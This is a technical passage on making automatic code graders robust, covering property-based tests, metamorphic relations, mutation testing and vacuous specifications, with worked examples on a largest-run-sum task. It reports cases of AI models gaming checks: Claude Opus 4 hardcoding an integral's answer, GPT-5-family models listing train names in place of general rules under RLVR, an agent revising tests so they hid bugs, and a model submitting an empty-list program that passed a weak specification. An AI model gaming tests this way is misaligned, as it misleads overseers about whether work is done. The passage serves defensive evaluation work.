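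Only correct outputs satisfy a full postcondition. For the largest-run task, the full postcondition is that the result equals the sum of some run and that no run has a larger sum. Hughes uses "postcondition" more broadly, for any property that relates the result of one call to its arguments. The last kind of property compares the program with a simpler model of the same task, as in the earlier random tests against a reference solution.

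The table below shows how often each of the four wrong programs breaks each of these properties, as a share of the 9,261 lists of three integers from −10 to 10.

| Property | Table | Table with fallback | Positives only | All-negative bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an integer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is at least the largest element | 85.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is at least the sum of the list | 48.2% | 23.3% | 4.2% | 0 |
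| Equals the sum of some run | 75.0% | 0 | 0 | 10.8% |
| Full postcondition, or agreement with the reference | 96.4% | 38.7% | 4.2% | 10.8% |

The property "at least the largest element" catches only the table program, which returns 0 for [1, 1]. The table-with-fallback program returns the largest element whenever it has no stored answer. The positives-only program always returns at least the largest element, and the all-negative bug produces 0, which is larger than any negative number. Checking both the sum of the list and the sums of its runs catches all four programs, though other wrong programs could satisfy both properties.

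On lists of three numbers, checking that the result is at least the sum of the list catches the positives-only program as often as a reference solution does, because the run the program misses is always the whole list. The check is weaker on longer lists. For [-9, 3, -1, 3], the program returns 3 instead of 5 but still passes, because the list sums to −4.

Weaker properties often take much less computation to check. Adding up 100,000 numbers takes one pass, while the slow reference can't handle a list that long. The sum can therefore catch a program that stores its totals in 32 bits, because the sum of 100,000 large positive numbers far exceeds anything such a program can return.

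### Which properties caught planted bugs

Hughes compared kinds of property on a small library that stores keys and values in search trees. He planted eight bugs in its functions for inserting, deleting and merging. Checking the invariant that every returned tree has its keys in order missed five of them. One of the missed bugs made the insert function discard the existing tree and return a new one with a single key, which passed the check because a tree with one key is always in order.

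Together, the postconditions caught all eight bugs. So did the properties that relate several calls and the model-based properties, which compare each tree with a plain sorted list after the same operation. For seven of the bugs, Hughes measured how many random tests each property needed to expose a bug it could detect. Model-based properties needed 5.8 tests on average and never more than about 10, while postconditions needed 77 on average and 245 in the slowest case.

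One likely reason is that Hughes's postconditions look up a single random key, which a bug may not have affected, while the model compares the entire contents of the tree. With the default generator, the random key was in the tree in only 21% of cases. Hughes raised this to 55% by drawing the keys from a smaller range.

He left the eighth bug out of the speed comparison because it had corrupted the tests. The faulty insert function stored some keys twice, and the generator used that function to build its trees. The delete and merge functions therefore received invalid trees and failed their tests, even though their code was correct. For the same reason, a grader's generator shouldn't call the submission's code.

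These figures come from one small library and bugs that Hughes chose himself. They don't measure how well each kind of property works on hardcoded answers.

### Properties written by language models

Writing good properties takes work. When Claessen and Hughes tested a program for matching logical terms, they found errors in their properties but no bugs in the program. They estimated that getting the properties right may have taken more effort than writing the program. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to write properties.

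Early results were modest. In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues (2023) gave models the documentation of 40 Python functions. In the best setup, GPT-4 listed up to five properties for a function and then wrote a test for each. Of the 733 resulting tests, 400 ran without errors, and 306 of those held on the real function in all 1,000 runs. The other 94 asserted properties that failed in at least one run.

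One of GPT-4's false properties, about the ISO standard for numbering the weeks of a year, was that a date's ISO year is always its calendar year, or the next year if the date falls in week 1. But January 1, 2021 belongs to week 53 of ISO year 2020. People can overlook such exceptions too. The paper illustrates its method with the property that the output of numpy.cumsum, which computes running totals, never decreases. This fails for [1, -1], whose running totals are 1 and 0.

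Other properties were true but too weak to catch many wrong outputs. The researchers measured this by changing the functions' outputs to break documented properties. GPT-4's working tests caught about 52% of the altered versions. They caught at least one altered version for only 20.5% of the 200 properties that GPT-4 had extracted from the documentation.

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) used an agent that could read the code, run its tests and revise those that seemed to give false alarms. The researchers told it to test only what the code or its documentation claimed. Running on Claude Opus 4.1, the agent examined 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports. Another step scored the reports, and the researchers reviewed 50 chosen at random from the top-scoring 80%. They judged 28 of them (56%) valid and 16 (32%) both valid and worth sending to the maintainers.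 Of the 21 reports with full marks on a later rubric, 18 were valid.

The properties the agent tested were often simple. NumPy's random numbers from the Wald distribution should never be negative, but the agent found that rounding errors sometimes made them negative. It also tested whether a function for calculating the date of Easter always returned a Sunday. The function sometimes didn't, and its maintainers said this was intended, because one of its modes uses a different calendar.

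Later, in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs, including databases, compilers and system software. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Of the remaining 136, maintainers confirmed 65 and fixed 23 of those, rejected 3, and had not yet answered 68.

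Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes or hangs. The rest concerned wrong results, which a test can detect only if it checks the output against some expectation. In one test, the agent compared text replacement in the ArangoDB database with Python's version and found that ArangoDB returned null instead of an empty string when the original text was empty.

The small number of rejections understates how often the agent's properties were wrong, because a language model had already discarded suspected false alarms and the researchers had read and reproduced every bug before reporting it. In a separate sample of 30 unfiltered test failures, only 9 (30%) were real bugs. For the tool by Vikram and colleagues, which doesn't run or revise its tests, the figure was 4 of 30 (13%).

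The agent's revisions can also hide bugs. In one case, it reported a failure in a PyTorch function, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused the failure. Naziri and colleagues recommend recording any inputs the agent excludes. Another test, for the PostgreSQL database, skipped every query that the server rejected, so it could never detect a valid query being wrongly rejected. A grader with the same flaw would accept a submission that rejected every input.

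*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared property-based tests with ordinary tests, both written by Claude Sonnet 4. It used 16 HumanEval tasks whose original solutions fail on rare or large inputs. Each kind of test exposed 11 of the 16 faulty solutions, and together they exposed 13. One solution returned one of two values depending on whether a number was prime, but returned the wrong one for zero and negative numbers. The property-based tests missed this because they generated only numbers from 1 upward, while the ordinary tests included 0, −1 and −7.

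The researchers had first removed faulty tests, which made up 7 of the 146 property tests (5%) and 48 of the 468 ordinary ones (10%). Property tests may be less prone to error because their author doesn't have to calculate an exact answer for each input. But the faulty property tests were spread over 5 of the 16 tasks, so if an evaluator left them in and required every test to pass, correct solutions to nearly a third of the tasks could fail.

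### What a false property does to correct code

A false property used to search for bugs wastes some of a reviewer's time, but an automatic grader that relies on it will reject every correct program tested on an input for which the property is false.

Suppose someone looks at the three visible largest-run tests and adds the property that the result is never negative. The property holds for those tests but is false for every all-negative list. For [-2, -7], the correct program returns −2 and fails the check, while the program with the all-negative bug returns 0 and passes.

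How often this happens depends on the generator. On lists of three numbers, each test has a 10.8% chance of breaking the property, so a correct program almost never passes 100 tests, and the evaluator will soon notice that something is wrong. On lists of ten numbers, the chance is only 0.06% per test, and 100 tests reject about 6% of correct submissions. Which ones fail changes with the seed, so the mistake is much harder to spot.

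A property can expose a real bug even if correct code doesn't always satisfy it. In the study by Maaz and colleagues, the agent tested whether a function always gave different lists different hashes. The function gave every list the same hash, which was clearly a bug. But the code was meant to sort each list before hashing it, and the agent's proposed fix kept that step, so the repaired function would still violate the property if the generator produced both [1, 2] and [2, 1].

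### Screening properties against a reference solution

Before using a property to grade submissions, an evaluator can check it on a reference solution. Vikram and colleagues used the real library functions as the reference, ran each test 1,000 times, and treated a property as false if its assertion ever failed. Compared with human judgments, this method raised no false alarms and missed only one faulty test, because none of the generated inputs triggered its false assertion.

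A thousand runs can be too few for a grader. On lists of ten numbers, they would miss the false "never negative" property more than half the time, as often as they miss the all-negative bug. If the reference satisfies a property on N random inputs, the property's failure rate is probably below 3/N, by the same rule as for programs. A grader that runs n tests per submission then has at most about a 3n/N chance of rejecting a correct program. With 100 tests per submission, keeping that chance below 1% takes 30,000 screening inputs for each property.

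Small inputs are also worth checking exhaustively. Thousands of the 137,560 lists of one to four integers from −9 to 9 break the "never negative" property. The simplest is [-1], which is easy to compare with the task statement. The evaluator should do this before deleting the property, because the reference solution or the generator could be at fault instead. Vikram and colleagues assumed a failure was more likely to come from the property than from the library, but called this a weak assumption. It would be weaker still for HumanEval, where 11% of the original reference solutions had defects.

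The evaluator shouldn't adjust properties or generators to fit the submission. If a model writes the tests and revises them until the program with the all-negative bug passes, the model may stop generating all-negative lists. Screening the tests against the reference avoids this, since the reference should handle those lists correctly.

If each input has only one correct output and the reference can handle every input used for grading, comparing outputs directly is at least as strong as checking any property. Properties are most useful for inputs the reference can't handle. For example, an evaluator can use the reference to check that the correct output is at least the sum of the list on short lists, then test solutions for that property on lists of 100,000 elements.

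Property checks also help when several outputs are valid, but then screening the properties against one reference solution isn't enough. In the version of the largest-run task that also asks where the best run starts and ends, [3, -3, 3] has three right answers. If the reference always chooses the earliest and shortest run, a property that requires this choice would pass the screening but reject correct programs that choose another run. Screening against several correct solutions that break ties differently would expose the problem.

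## Checking how outputs change when inputs are transformed

A tester can often predict how changing an input should affect the output, even without knowing the correct output. In a road network where every street runs both ways, the shortest route from a to b is as long as the shortest route from b to a. If a program gives 34 km for one direction and 31 km for the other, at least one answer is wrong.

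Such a rule is a metamorphic relation. The evaluator runs the program on a source input, transforms that input into a follow-up input, runs the program again and compares the two outputs. In symbols, a relation for a program P says that

if Rᵢ(x, x′), then Rₒ(P(x), P(x′)),

where x is the source input and x′ the follow-up input. In the road example, Rᵢ means that the start and end have swapped places, and Rₒ means that the two lengths are equal. A violation proves that P has a bug, but it doesn't show which of the two outputs is wrong.

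Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the name in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). They wanted to get more use out of tests that a program had already passed. One of their examples is a binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. A bug makes it skip an element whenever it moves to the right half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program still finds 25 in the right place. Searching next for its neighbors, 18 and 40, exposes the bug because the program finds neither.

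Another example is a program that solves a system of linear equations. An evaluator can check a solution by substituting it into the equations, but this doesn't test the program on other inputs. Swapping two equations leaves the solution unchanged, but it can make the program start its calculation from a different equation and trigger a bug that didn't occur with the original order. Testers of numerical programs had used identities in this way before 1998, according to a survey by Segura, Sánchez and colleagues.

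### Four relations for the largest-run task

- Reversing the list leaves the answer unchanged, because every run keeps its sum.
- Multiplying every element by the same positive number multiplies the answer by that number.
- Joining two lists with a very negative number between them gives the larger of their two answers, because no run gains by crossing the separator.
- Splitting a positive element into two positive neighbors with the same sum leaves the answer unchanged, because a run that includes one of the neighbors gains by including the other.

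The following function checks all four and returns the names of those that the program violates:

```python
import random

def violated(program, xs, ys, k):
    fx, fy = program(list(xs)), program(list(ys))
    wall = -1 - sum(abs(v) for v in xs + ys)
    tests = {"reverse": (xs[::-1], fx),
             "multiply": ([k * x for x in xs], k * fx),
             "join": (xs + [wall] + ys, max(fx, fy))}
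    i = xs.index(max(xs))
    if xs[i] > 1:
        a = random.randint(1, xs[i] - 1)
        tests["split"] = (xs[:i] + [a, xs[i] - a] + xs[i + 1:], fx)
    return [name for name, (follow_up, expected) in tests.items()
            if program(follow_up) != expected]
```

The expected values come from the program's own outputs on the source inputs, so the function doesn't need stored answers or a reference solution. The table below uses the visible test [2, 3] as the source input. Both table programs correctly return 5 for it but violate every relation (wrong outputs are in bold).

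| Transformation of [2, 3] | Follow-up input | Expected | Table | Table with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | [3, 2] | 5 | **0** | **3** |
| Multiply by 2 | [4, 6] | 10 | **0** | **6** |
| Join to [4, -6, 1] with -100 | [2, 3, -100, 4, -6, 1] | 5 | **0** | **4** |
| Split 3 into 1 and 2 | [2, 1, 2] | 5 | **0** | **2** |

The positives-only program and the program with the all-negative bug satisfy all four relations on every input. This is possible because satisfying a relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, as *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) states.

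### Visible tests as source inputs

Reversing [2, 3] exposes the table-with-fallback program because [2, 3] is in the table and [3, 2] isn't, so the program handles them by different rules. Among the 441 lists of two integers from −10 to 10, only [2, 3] and [3, 2] make either table program break the reversal relation, so an evaluator who drew source lists at random would need 660 of them for a 95% chance of finding a violation. Even the table program, which comparison with a reference solution exposes almost immediately, is hard to catch this way. Most of its wrong answers are 0, and answers of 0 remain consistent with each other when lists are reversed, doubled, joined or split. An evaluator without known answers should therefore use the inputs from the visible tests as the first source lists.

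One visible test and one relation may not be enough to expose a hardcoded solution. Reversing [4, -6, 1] doesn't expose the table-with-fallback program, because the largest element is the right answer in both directions. Splitting the largest element exposes the program when applied to any of the three visible tests. Splitting also works well on random inputs. It catches the program on about 77% of lists of three integers from −10 to 10, while comparing the program's output with a reference solution's catches it on 39% of the same lists. A relation can therefore also produce better test inputs. The fallback often gives the right answer for the original list, but after the split, returning the largest element is always wrong unless another element tied with the one that was split.

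A solver who knows the grader will reverse the visible lists can store the reversed lists too. The evaluator can prevent this by choosing the multiplier, the second list and the place to split at random after the solver has finished.

The same approach would expose the wrong answer that Claude Opus 4 hardcoded for one integral from 0 to 1. That integral must equal the sum of the integrals from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.4 to 1. The function computes both of those correctly, so their sum differs from the hardcoded answer.

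### Renaming the trains

Helff and colleagues found models listing eastbound trains by name instead of writing a general rule. They detect this with isomorphic perturbation testing. The grader checks the model's rule on the original trains, then replaces the names of all the trains and cars, keeps their colors and other attributes, and checks the rule again. A rule such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car" passes both checks. The researchers count a list of names as a shortcut because it passes only the first check.

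The lists are table programs written in logic. Most simply name the trains, but GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a general rule, in which a train is eastbound if it has any of a list of individual cars. Renaming only the trains would not have exposed that list. The transformation here provides names that the solver couldn't have stored. It isn't needed as a substitute for an oracle, because the researchers already know the right labels for the renamed trains.

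The test set had 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. GPT-5-mini took 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high, although the high-effort counts by difficulty add up to 83. More effort also produced more real solutions. On the hardest tasks, the share for which GPT-5-mini found a rule that still held after renaming rose from 8% at low effort to 44% at high effort. The larger GPT-5 took 4 shortcuts, while the smaller GPT-5-nano took 368.

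None of the models trained without RLVR took shortcuts, so the researchers called the behavior specific to RLVR. But they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three RLVR-trained Olmo models took no shortcuts either, which weakens the evidence from this comparison. The third, Olmo-3.1 32B, took 13 shortcuts. It had the same training as one of the other two, but with more RLVR.

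The training experiment is better evidence about the cause because it changed only how the grader checked the rule. The researchers trained each copy of the model, Olmo-3-7B, for about 500 steps. In the run rewarded on the original trains, the scores under the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original trains kept rising while the score on the renamed ones leveled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run rewarded on the renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero.

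These results come from one pair of runs on a small model and one family of tasks. The researchers leave open whether larger models would behave the same way and whether the shortcuts appear in other kinds of reasoning. The method also misses a rule that fits the labels through an accidental pattern in the colors. Renaming leaves every attribute in place, so such a rule passes both checks. Catching it would take new trains, just as catching the positives-only program takes new kinds of lists.

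### Relations with a guarantee

For some mathematical functions, a few relations are enough to show that a program is right on most inputs. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, developed tests of this kind, which use only the program itself and some simple arithmetic. The best known is the linearity test. It picks two random inputs x and y and checks whether

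P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y).

*Lecture 16* (Moshkovitz, 2016) calls a function that takes a string of bits and returns one bit "linear" if it adds up a fixed selection of the bits and returns whether the total is odd or even. The test for linearity needs only three runs of the program.

A linear function always passes the test. It is harder to prove that a function which passes almost every time must agree with some linear function on almost all inputs. In *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues study how the chance of failing the test depends on the share of inputs where the function differs from the nearest linear one. If that share is d, the test fails at most 3d of the time, which is easy to show because the test uses only three points, each uniformly random.

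A program that passes the linearity test may still be close to the wrong linear function. For example, if the task is to find the remainder when x is divided by a fixed number R, a program that always returns 0 passes, and so does one that returns the remainder of 2x. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes a second check, the neighbor test, which both of these programs fail. It requires that adding 1 to x adds 1 to the output, except when the output wraps from R − 1 back to 0.

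To see why the two tests together are enough, let e(x) be the difference between the program's output and the right answer. If the program always satisfies the linearity relation, then e(x + y) = e(x) + e(y). If it also always satisfies the neighbor relation, then e(x + 1) = e(x), so e is the same number for every input. By the linearity relation, that number equals itself plus itself, so it must be 0 and the program makes no errors. Most of the theorem's proof shows that a similar conclusion holds when the program satisfies the relations on most inputs rather than all.

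For a program that multiplies two n-bit integers, the test tries 1,152 ln(2/β) random cases, where β is the risk of a wrong verdict that the evaluator will accept. It fails the program if more than 1 in 144 cases break the linearity relation. With probability at least 1 − β, the test passes any program that is wrong on at most 1/864 of inputs and fails any program that is wrong on at least 1/16. The guarantee doesn't cover programs with error rates in between.

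With β = 0.05, this takes 4,250 cases and 12,750 runs of the program. Given a trusted reference solution, 47 random tests have a 95% chance of exposing a program that is wrong on 1/16 of inputs. The first method needs more runs partly because it tolerates programs with very rare errors, but also because it works without known right answers.

In return, the guarantee covers any fixed program, including a table of stored products with any fallback, which fails the test if it is wrong on at least 1/16 of inputs. A single special case is too rare to affect the test, but the same theory offers a way to find one. To check a particular product x · y, Warmbrand splits each number into two random parts, has the program multiply the parts, combines the four results, and takes the most common answer over many repetitions. If the program has passed the test, this answer is almost certainly right, so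 the program is wrong on that input if it returns a different answer when computing x · y directly.

### How many relations match an oracle

The largest-run task has no such theorem, and neither do most programming tasks, so the evidence on how well a handful of ordinary relations works comes from experiments. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) gave students three hours of training and then up to 90 minutes per program to write relations for five Java programs, including one that multiplies matrices and one that packs items into knapsacks. The students produced 99 valid relations. The researchers then generated thousands of faulty versions of the programs, each with one small change made automatically, and counted how many the relations exposed with about 1,000 test inputs.

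They scored each result on a scale where 0 meant the relations caught no more faulty versions than an evaluator who only notices crashes, and 1 meant the relations caught as many as random testing with the correct program as the oracle. Of the 99 single relations, 19 scored at least 0.9 and 14 scored below 0.1. Depending on the program, it took three to six arbitrarily chosen relations to reach an average of 0.9. All the relations for a program together scored between 0.96 and 1.18. Scores can exceed 1 because the follow-up inputs are new tests, as with the split lists above.

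Four assessors also grouped similar relations together, and the researchers compared sets drawn from different groups with sets drawn at random. The varied sets caught more faulty versions overall and gave more consistent results, although the gain in the average was not statistically significant for two of the five programs. The students' relations also exposed three real bugs in the original code, two in the knapsack program and one in the matrix program.

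These results don't carry over to hardcoded solutions. Liu and colleagues explain the success of a few relations by assuming that a faulty program is close to a correct one, because its author was trying to get it right. A table program doesn't fit this assumption at all. Even a bug that does fit it can go undetected, as the all-negative bug does by satisfying all four largest-run relations. Ordinary bugs can also be much harder to catch in other programs. *NOETHER* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of machine-learning classifiers in which existing relations caught only 14.8% of 709 faulty versions.

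### Generating relations

Writing relations takes knowledge of the task, and few developers do it. *MR-COUPLER* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 1% of the tests examined contained a relation. The paper's tool looks for pairs of functions in the same code that belong together, such as one that encrypts a text and one that decrypts it, and asks a language model to write a relation between them. In one example, the encryption function ignored the user's key and used a default one. Its output looked as random as it should, but decrypting it with the user's key didn't return the original text.

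Language models also write false relations, so the tool filters them. It tests each relation on more inputs, using both the original program and copies with artificial errors. A true relation shouldn't fail more often on the original than on the damaged copies. The tool produced valid tests for over 90% of its tasks, with 37% fewer false alarms than earlier methods, and exposed 22 of 50 real bugs. A grader should run this filter on a reference solution rather than on the submission, since the comparison relies on the undamaged program being the better one. The tool also needs a second function to pair with the first, which the largest-run task doesn't have.

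Li and colleagues try to derive relations from the mathematics of a whole family of programs. Experts describe the family's structure, including its symmetries and orderings, and an algorithm then turns the description into patterns for relations. The reversal relation, for instance, comes from a symmetry of the largest-run task. The researchers prove that the algorithm is complete within a stated scope, but they give two relations from nuclear reactor safety that it can't produce. They don't claim that it beats existing tools on average, and it still needs experts to describe each family.

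### Relations that correct programs break

Of the 110 relations that the students proposed to Liu and colleagues, 11 were invalid. The trainers could usually spot an invalid relation in under a minute, but they knew the specifications well. In an automatic grader, an invalid relation does the same harm as a false property.

Often the relation is nearly right but lacks a condition. Multiplying [2, 3] by −1 gives [−2, −3], whose largest run sum is −2, not −5. Splitting 3 into 5 and −2 raises the answer from 3 to 5. The separator between two lists must also be negative enough. The lists [7, 5] and [8, 6] have answers 12 and 14, but joining them with −10 between them gives 16, the sum of the whole joined list. When both answers are positive, the separator must be at least as far below zero as the smaller answer. The function above uses a much more negative separator, which is always safe mathematically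 but may be outside the range of valid inputs.

A transformation can turn a valid input into an invalid one. Chen and colleagues warn that swapping the two ends of a route works only if every road runs both ways. In the largest-run task, a list can have at most 100,000 elements, each between −10⁹ and 10⁹, so splitting an element can make the list too long, and doubling the elements can put them out of range. Invalid inputs can also make a correct program overflow. No valid list has a sum above 10¹⁴, so a program can safely store sums in 64 bits. But multiplying the elements of the list with the largest sum by 100,000 raises that sum to 10¹⁹, which doesn't fit.

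When wraparound is part of the task, the relation has to include it. In the multiplication test, x₁ + x₂ can exceed the largest n-bit number, in which case the test subtracts 2ⁿ before running the program. Warmbrand then adds y · 2ⁿ back to the program's output. Without this correction, the relation would fail for a perfect multiplier in almost half of the random cases.

Rounding can break a relation even when both inputs are valid. If the largest-run task allowed decimals, the correct program would return 0.6000000000000001 for [0.1, 0.2, 0.3] and 0.6 for the reversed list, because it adds the numbers in a different order. Allowing a small tolerance when comparing the outputs solves this. Multiplying by 2 is also safer than multiplying by 3, since computers store decimals in binary and can normally double them without rounding.

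When several answers tie, a relation can fail a correct program if it constrains more of the output than the task does. In the version of the task that also asks where the best run starts and ends, a relation might require those positions to be mirrored when the list is reversed. The list [3, -3, 3] is its own reverse, so a program that reports the first element will report it both times and fail, although its answer is right. The relation should compare only the sums, and a separate checker can confirm that the reported run has that sum. Chen and colleagues likewise require routes to have equal lengths but not to follow the same path.

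Running the relations on a reference solution catches many of these mistakes, as it does for properties, but not all. Python's integers never overflow, so a Python reference would satisfy the multiplication relation on inputs that make a correct C++ program overflow. The evaluator therefore has to run the validator on every follow-up input as well as the source inputs.

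## Wrong programs that satisfy every stated property

Properties and metamorphic relations are necessary for correctness but rarely sufficient. A degenerate program is a wrong program that satisfies every property and relation the grader checks. For example, if the grader checks only that a sorting program's output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order.

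Each degenerate program shows that a property is missing. The table below starts from "the output is in order" and adds one property at a time. The input is [3, 1, 3], so the correct output is [1, 3, 3].

| Wrong output that still passes | Property that rules it out |
|---|---|
| [] | The output is as long as the input |
| [0, 0, 0] | Every number in the output occurs in the input |
| [1, 1, 1] | Every number in the input occurs in the output |
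| [1, 1, 3] | Every number occurs equally often in both |

Only the sorted list satisfies both the order property and the last property, so the evaluator can drop the three in between. The evaluator still needs to keep the order property, because a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies the last one.

### Closing the gaps in the largest-run task

A program that always returns 0 passes all four relations for the largest-run task, because its answers always agree with each other. Three properties remove this program and the two that survive after it:

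| Wrong program | Input | Result | Right answer | Property that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | [1, 1] | 0 | 2 | At least the largest element |
| Positives only | [3, -1, 3] | 3 | 5 | At least the sum of the list |
| All-negative bug | [-2, -7] | 0 | -2 | Equals the sum of some run |

A wrong program can still satisfy all three properties and all four relations. The program below compares the largest element with the sum of the list and keeps the larger, then splits the list at every copy of its smallest element and does the same for each piece.

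```python
def cut_at_smallest(xs):
    best, piece, low = max(max(xs), sum(xs)), [], min(xs)
    for x in xs + [low]:
        if x != low:
            piece.append(x)
        elif piece:
            best = max(best, cut_at_smallest(piece))
            piece = []
    return best
```

The program returns 4 for [-1, 3, -1, 3], but the right answer is 5. The seven checks would not expose this error, however many tests were run. Comparing the program with a reference solution would expose it, since the program is wrong on 0.8% of lists of four integers from −10 to 10.

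The full postcondition specifies the task completely. It requires that no run has a larger sum than the result and that the result is the sum of some run. If m is the right answer, the first property makes the result at least m and the second makes it at most m, so the result must equal m. Neither property is enough alone. A program that always returns 10¹⁵ satisfies the first, because no valid list has a run with a sum that large, and a program that returns the first element satisfies the second.

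A set of properties is complete if no wrong program satisfies all of them. (Barr and colleagues would call such an oracle sound; writers on specifications and on oracles use "complete" in opposite senses.) A relation can also help to complete a set. Suppose that removing an element from either end of a list never raises the result, and that the result is always at least the sum of the list. Removing elements from the ends can leave any run, so the result for the whole list is at least the result for the run, which is at least the run's sum. The first of the two properties therefore follows without adding up every run. The relation also exposes `cut_at_smallest`, which returns 4 for [-1, 3, -1, 3] but 5 after the first element is removed. The argument works only if the relation holds for every removal, so a grader that tries only a few can miss a violation.

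### Writing the laziest program that passes

To look for gaps in a set of properties, the evaluator can write the simplest programs that might pass: one that returns a constant, one that returns its input unchanged, and one that returns part of the input, such as the first or largest element. If a program passes, the evaluator finds an input on which it is wrong, adds a property that rejects the wrong output, checks the new property against the reference solution, and repeats the process.

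*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, applies this idea to large tasks. In a web-page layout task, `display: block` is the right value for most elements, so a program that always printed it could earn a lot of partial credit. To prevent this, the grader credits an element only if all its layout values are right. In a task to build a Lua interpreter, some test programs must stop with an error, which catches an interpreter whose `assert` never fails. When an agent extends its own earlier code, the tests for each new step include only cases that the earlier code fails, so an agent that leaves the code unchanged earns no credit for that step.

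The evaluator can also test properties without writing a program, by pairing an input with a wrong output and checking that some property rejects the pair. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) uses such pairs to find specifications that are too weak. For the largest-run task, the property "at least the largest element" is not enough, because it accepts the wrong output 3 for the input [3, -1, 3].

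The search can continue indefinitely unless someone proves that the set of properties is complete. It is reasonable to stop once the surviving wrong programs are more complicated than a correct solution, as `cut_at_smallest` is. A lazy solver has little reason to write such a program, though an honest solver with a bad idea might.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing automates part of this search. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or a different operator. Each copy is a mutant, and a test or property that rejects it "kills" it. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) defines the mutation score as

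killed mutants / (valid mutants − equivalent mutants).

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so it satisfies every property that the original satisfies. For example, if the central line of the largest-run solution is `cur = cur + x if cur > 0 else x`, changing `>` to `>=` makes no difference, because both branches give x when `cur` is 0.

Here are four mutants of the correct largest-run program that aren't equivalent to it:

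| Change | Input | Result | Right answer | Only property that kills it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `max(x, cur + x)` to `cur + x` | [-5, 3] | -2 | 3 | At least the largest element |
| `max(best, cur)` to `cur` | [3, -5] | -2 | 3 | At least the largest element |
| `max(x, cur + x)` to `x` | [1, 1] | 1 | 2 | At least the sum of the list |
| `xs[1:]` to `xs` | [2] | 4 | 2 | Equals the sum of some run |

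The first property alone gets a mutation score of 50%, the first two get 75%, and all three get 100%. But the wrong program `return max(max(xs), sum(xs))` also satisfies all three properties, and it returns 3 instead of 5 for [-9, 3, -1, 3]. A perfect score shows only that the properties catch the mutants the tool made. Most of those mutants are close to the correct program, while programs that return constants or stored answers are far from it, so the evaluator should add these lazy programs to the mutants by hand.

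Researchers also use mutants to assess specifications for formal verification, in which a tool tries to prove that a program meets a written specification on every valid input. A proof removes the risk that tests missed a bad input, but it doesn't rule out wrong outputs that the specification allows. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes a program that should return the elements two arrays have in common. Deleting one block makes the program always return an empty list, yet it still passes verification. The specification requires every returned element to be in both arrays, but doesn't require every shared element to be returned.

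Amaral and colleagues made 118,458 mutants (copies with a small change to the code) of 794 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They examined by hand 284 of the mutants that still passed verification and found five specifications that needed strengthening, about one for every 241 lines of code. A mutant that passes doesn't always point to a weak specification, because the change may not affect what the program does.

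A mutation score also gives little indication of what to fix. In *Spec-Harness* (2026), a language model wrote a specification for a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. The specification covers only lowercase letters and requires only that the result be some capital letter, so a function that always returned "A" would satisfy it. It killed 36% of 33 mutants, compared with 94% for an exact specification. But even an empty specification killed 9%, because the verifier failed to prove a range check in the changed code. An evaluator should therefore measure the score of an empty specification first and compare the others with it.

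### Properties that check nothing

A property is vacuous if it holds only because its condition is never met. For example, the true property "if every element is negative, the result is the largest element" catches the all-negative bug, but with random lists of ten integers from −10 to 10, more than half of all 1,000-test runs would report 1,000 passes without checking the property once.

To count the real checks, the property can return a third value when its condition fails:

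```python
from collections import Counter

def negative_case(xs, out):
    return out == max(xs) if max(xs) < 0 else None

def tally(prop, program, inputs):
    return Counter(prop(xs, program(list(xs))) for xs in inputs)
```

Only the `True` and `False` results count as tests. If 999 results are `None` and one is `True`, the evaluator has run one test and should change the generator.

Sometimes a property's condition depends on the output, so a submission can pass by never meeting the condition. For example, an empty output satisfies "every element of the output occurs in the input" because it has no elements to check. A better input generator can't fix this, but comparing how often the condition holds for the submission and for the reference solution can reveal it. If the condition holds in 900 of 1,000 tests of the reference solution and in none for the submission, the submission has avoided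 the property.

Some properties are vacuous for every input. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives `assert True` as an example of a useless check that a model can write. Training can encourage models to write such checks. *SpecRL* (2026) rewards a model for writing specifications, and a vacuous one that passes verification can score higher than a serious attempt that fails. The system therefore gives no reward for `ensures true`, which accepts every output, or `requires false`, which declares every input invalid.

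### How often specifications are incomplete

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. One specification was meant to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. It required the result to be in order, and required that

x is in the result if and only if x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result.

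A model wrote a program that returns the empty list for every input, and the proof checker accepted it. No x is in an empty list, and no x occurs in it exactly once, so both sides of the condition are always false. Any ordered selection of distinct input elements would also pass, because leaving out an element makes both sides false for it. The file contained a commented-out example whose expected output had six numbers, and running it would have shown that the program was wrong.

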